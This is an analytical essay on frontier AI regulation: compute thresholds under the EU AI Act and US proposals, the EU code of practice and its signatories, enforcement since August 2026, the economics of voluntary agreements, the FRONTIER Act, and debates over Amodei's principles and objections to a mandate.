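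The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was one of the subjects companies were least open about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall cannot all be attributed to the revocation, because the researchers had also changed some of their questions and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Reports under the order were confidential, so the public would not have seen them, and OpenAI had already refused to publish GPT-4's training compute seven months before Biden signed the order. The index is better evidence that many developers do not volunteer their training compute when nobody requires it.

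### Europe's lower compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations knows in advance that it will pass the threshold, so it cannot wait until training ends to notify the Commission.

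The tenfold gap between the two compute thresholds matters in practice. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in 2024. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one.

A developer may contest the European presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is unusually capable.

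### A developer that stays below the line

The power to designate smaller models matters because compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Suppose a developer trains a new model every year with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European compute threshold, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. Its second model would be as capable as a first-year model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Its fifth would be as capable as one trained with 1.4 × 10²⁶, which would have exceeded the American compute threshold too. The developer would never have to notify anyone, even without hiding anything.

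Something like this has already happened. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × active parameters × pieces of text,

where the active parameters are the weights that a model uses to process each piece. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European compute threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta had used. DeepSeek nevertheless reported better results than Llama 3.1 405B on most tests.

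A developer can also raise capability by letting a finished model work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. Lowering the compute threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also cover companies whose models pose no danger. The EU's approach of checking compute first and capability second seems the better compromise, although someone at the Commission still has to notice when a small model is exceptionally capable.

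### What reports from cloud providers would add

Developers calculate the compute figures they report, and officials have few ways to check them. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the ones about compute.

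Cloud providers could supply an independent figure for compute use because they already meter it for billing. Suppose a developer buys 4 × 10²⁵ operations from each of three providers but declares a total of 9 × 10²⁵ to stay under an American-style threshold of 10²⁶. Each provider's figure would be below the threshold, but an agency that received all three reports could add them up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and ask for an explanation. This works only if providers report customers well below the threshold and the agency can tell that the three accounts belong to the same company.

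A few cloud companies could report on many developers, much as security firms watch thousands of networks. But a bill for chip time does not show whether the customer was training a model or running an existing one. Google and Meta can also train models in their own data centres without renting from anyone. Cloud reports would not catch the developer that keeps to 9 × 10²⁴ operations a year either, because its bills would match its honest declaration.

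Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

### What a company gains by signing the EU code

The AI Act uses compute to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

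The EU's voluntary code of practice, written by thirteen independent experts, sets out one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is aimed at providers of the most advanced models.

Providers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission offers signatories simpler compliance, less paperwork and more predictable enforcement, because it will mainly check whether they follow the code. Providers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that these providers compare their measures with the code's point by point, and warned that they might receive more requests for information and access to their models.

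This largely removes the problem of waiting for others to join. Suppose complying through the code costs a company €4 million and proving compliance in its own way costs €6 million. Signing then saves €2 million even if no rival signs. In the tipping rule, the value to a lone member already exceeds the cost, so there is no tipping point. A company that refuses to sign also can't free-ride, because it still has to pay for compliance.

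### Who signed, and who did not

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A later list from the European Commission has 21 names. The companies that dropped off were small, and the list still includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members have therefore signed.

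Meta is the exception. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta might also have expected that its own route to compliance would be cheaper, or that the Commission would not enforce the rules very strictly.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and called the copyright rules an overreach. For safety monitoring, its partial signature is worth about as much as a full one. It also suggests an advantage of dividing a code into chapters, since a company that objected to one part of a single document might have rejected all of it.

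DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. They still have to obey the Act if they place a general-purpose model on the European market, so the Act covers more companies than the code. When a company doesn't sign, the Commission mainly loses convenience, because it can compare signatories against one standard but has to study Meta's approach separately.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion, while California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Models already on sale before August 2025 have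 until August 2027 to comply.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal questions on 24 August. It expected companies to have worked out by then whether their models posed systemic risk, and to have signed the code or complied with its chapters in another way. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests.

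Some of the questions were about safety and others about copyright and transparency. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) adds that the copyright and transparency questions went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training content. If this Spanish technology site is right, companies that stayed away from the voluntary process have begun to face extra scrutiny for it.

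Signatories can still face questions about their conduct. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details of their recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to the report that Uuk summarises, the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

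It is less certain whether the Commission can handle the answers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a letter. A draft procedure would at least give investigators more time by restarting the five-year limit for imposing a fine at each of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). No fine under these rules had been reported by early December.

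### Does the threat of a law make companies volunteer?

Companies signed the EU code after a law had been enacted. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator that negotiates with a polluting company when the legislature might or might not pass a law.

Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. The company should accept a voluntary agreement that costs it up to 40, provided the agreement removes the threat of the law. If the chance drops to 10%, it should accept no more than 10. How far below that limit the two sides settle depends on their relative bargaining power. A weak threat can therefore lead to an agreement that everyone signs but that protects the public much less than the law would have.

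In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) looked at the same threat from the campaigners' side. If a strict law is worth 10 to them and campaigning for it costs 4, they will campaign. An industry can prevent this by voluntarily doing enough to give them 6, because the law would then add only 4, which is no more than the campaign costs. Both sides may be better off because neither has to pay for a political fight.

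They tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more in states where membership was higher. This supports the theory, but the measure is imperfect. A state with many conservationists also has many customers and neighbours who dislike pollution, and companies might be responding to them rather than to the threat of new laws.

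The threat of regulation is harder to use against a group of companies. If Congress would hold off once five of six developers had joined a voluntary scheme, the sixth could stay out and still escape the law. Avoiding regulation is then a threshold public good for the industry, and each company is tempted to let the others provide it. A threat aimed at companies that refuse to join works better. The EU's approach is close to this, because a company that does not sign the code of practice faces the same law with a heavier burden of proof.

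American experience with AI fits the theory loosely. Transparency scores fell the year the federal government dropped its reporting requirement. In September 2026, two months after a bill in Congress proposed mandatory outside audits, six companies promised at the White House to hire auditors. But OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face also became public in July, and the bad publicity alone might have persuaded the companies.

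The threat of federal legislation may now be growing, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have said they will make AI a priority. However, Steven Cohen of Columbia University, interviewed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Segerson and Miceli's reasoning suggests that companies will concede little in response to a bill they expect the president to veto.

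State laws are a more credible threat because California, New York and Illinois have already passed some, but federal bills could remove that threat. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and Senate negotiators discussed a similar override in September. If Congress blocked the states and then enacted only weak duties, companies would have less reason to volunteer than they do now.

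### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill dated 22 July 2026 and sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It applies to any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties as the developer's revenue and AI spending rise. Each tier in the table also includes the duties of the tiers above it.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
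|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A large developer that failed to register could not legally develop or operate a frontier model, and would face a penalty of $10,000 for each day it did so. The penalty for most other breaches of the reporting rules would be up to $1 million a day. The government would publish the list of registered developers, so outsiders could finally calculate the participation rate.

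The bill also addresses some of the weaknesses of voluntary audits. The annual auditor checks only whether a large developer has followed its own framework, so a developer could pass with a weak one, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The verifier must judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, and sends its report to the department and the company at the same time. The verifier can lose its licence if it approves safeguards that turn out to be inadequate, unless it had recommended the right fix and the developer ignored it. An auditor under the Joint Commitment of September 2026 has much less reason to be strict.

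The tiers leave gaps, though. A developer counts as large only if it meets both financial tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI and sold nothing would not qualify. It would not need a framework or an auditor, even if it had trained one of the most capable models in the world.

A worse flaw is that the bill lets officials only raise the compute threshold, even though they must review it every two years and take better methods into account. The developer in the earlier example, whose fifth model matched a first-year model of 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, would stay outside the law unless Congress amended it. Letting officials lower the threshold too, or designate an exceptional model as the EU can, would solve this.

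Other proposals were circulating by the autumn. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The Senate draft that would override state laws would also impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by December.

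### Amodei's five principles

Companies usually resist laws that would bind them, so it is notable that the head of one asked for more than the FRONTIER Act contains. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton describes in more detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
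2. Government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release or its internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period would keep a much stronger new model from immediately helping to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

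On the second principle, Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The government had used no such process when it forced his company to withdraw two models in June.

Amodei argues for a law because of the weakest-link problem, in which a single company that defects can endanger the public even if most of the others operate safely. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the training of its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also makes each new model wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable ones, but that is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei would have the law impose on every company.

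Amodei still sees a role for voluntary action through a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce, but it is his own account, and a company competing for staff can choose practices that are visible but require little effort.

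### Objections to a mandate, and replies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb, and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

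Fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies, which supports his argument up to a point. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they would take 0.15% of AI spending at a company that just qualifies as very large under the FRONTIER Act, 1.5% at one that just qualifies as large, and half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. But the bill requires audits only from $1 billion of spending, far above such a start-up's budget.

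The bill's treatment of custom models is a more serious problem. It counts the compute used in a model's original training as well as in any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), so a small company that adapted a very large open model might count as a frontier developer and have to publish reports. Congress could copy the Commission's guidelines, under which a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute.

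A more generous exemption for small companies weakens the capture objection but lets more risk escape monitoring. VandeHei and Allen point out in reply to Sacks that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. The exemption does little harm for compute and audits, where five or so companies do most of the relevant work, but more for misuse, where safety is a weakest-link good.

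Another objection is that companies would report defensively. A developer that faces a fine of $1 million a day for breaking its own framework has a strong incentive to have lawyers write it in terms too vague to breach. The bill's minimum requirements are meant to prevent this, but how well they work will depend on the officials who draft them. The bill also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as the Commerce Department gets the full text, so engineers can be more open with officials than with the public.

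The bill undermines this by letting state attorneys general choose to receive incident reports. They can sue over violations of the same reporting rules, and California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A developer would in effect be reporting to an office that might sue it. Experience in aviation suggests that reports would probably be better if they went first to an office with no power to sue.

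*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to official approval. The advantage of liability is that nobody has to decide in advance which models are dangerous. But it works only after someone has been hurt and can prove who was responsible, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. The two approaches can also be combined, as in the EU, where stricter product liability rules will apply alongside the AI Act from 9 December 2026.

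A mandate can also fail because the government lacks the staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology examined one proposal for compulsory testing before release, in which developers could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. It concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the testers had the capacity to do the work. Giving the government the power to block a model, as Amodei proposes, removes this loophole but creates a queue if there are too few testers. The institute thought that a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs.

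The hardest objection is that if American companies have to wait and Chinese ones do not, the rules may shift the lead to developers that nobody in Washington can inspect. In reply, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation. Slowing foreign rivals in this way would let American companies wait with less risk to their lead, but the measures would not reveal anything about what those rivals are building.

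Governments have some leverage over foreign companies because they can restrict access to domestic customers. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that operate in American commerce wherever they are based, just as the EU now questions American companies about incidents in the companies' own test environments. A Chinese developer would have to register to sell to American businesses. Governments have little leverage over a developer that gives its model away, because it has no customers to lose and Americans could download the model from a server abroad.
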